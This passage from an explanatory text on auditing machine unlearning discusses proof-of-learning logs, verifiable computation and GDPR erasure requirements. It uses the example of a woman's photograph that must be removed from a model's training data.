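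An auditor with limited access has to trust that the company supplied the real models. Someone must also keep the original model for the audit, although it is still influenced by the removed samples. Gulati and Wunder also warn that an insider with both models and a list of candidates could find out whose data the company deleted.

### Evidence about the process

In 2021, Thudi and colleagues considered whether training records could prove unlearning, since the finished weights cannot. They built on *proof-of-learning*, a scheme in which the developer logs the weights at intervals during training, along with the batches and settings used. An auditor loads one set of logged weights, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that the result matches the next logged set, within a tolerance for rounding error.

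After a deletion request, the company could present a log of retraining in which the woman's photograph never appears. This would give the auditor a checkable account of how the weights were produced, which no output test provides. But it would not prove that the photograph was absent, because a batch without it can produce nearly the same weight update as a batch with it. Such logs, known as proof-of-learning, were also designed for disputes over who owns a model, where a thief has only the final weights, whereas in a deletion dispute the audited company holds the full training history. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can game some verification schemes.

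Thudi and colleagues see *verifiable computation* as a more promising direction. The developer supplies a proof, usually cryptographic, that a particular program ran on particular data and produced a particular result. The auditor then knows which data went into each step, but not where the data came from. If a second copy of the woman's photograph is in the retain set under another name, the proof will be valid even though the model has still learned from her picture. Thudi and colleagues therefore expect auditors to need rules and records about the data's origin as well, and leave the details to later work.

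How much such a proof adds depends on the unlearning method. If the company retrained, and the records of its data are reliable, a proof that training used only the retain set would settle the question without any output test. If it used an approximate method, the proof shows only that the method ran, and output tests or certificates are still needed to show whether the method removes the influence of the forget set. An audit like that of Sarmasarkar and colleagues can test the method, and a proof of computation can then show that the company used it to produce the released model.

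The evidence an auditor needs also depends on the legal source. Gulati and Wunder observe that Article 17 of the GDPR does not specify how to test a trained model for the remaining influence of erased data. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous covers both queries and direct extraction. An outsider can investigate the queries, but checking for direct extraction requires access to the model itself. A company that answers an erasure request by retraining, as CNIL suggests, has to show that it left out the woman's photograph. Records of the training run are more direct evidence of that than the model's answers.
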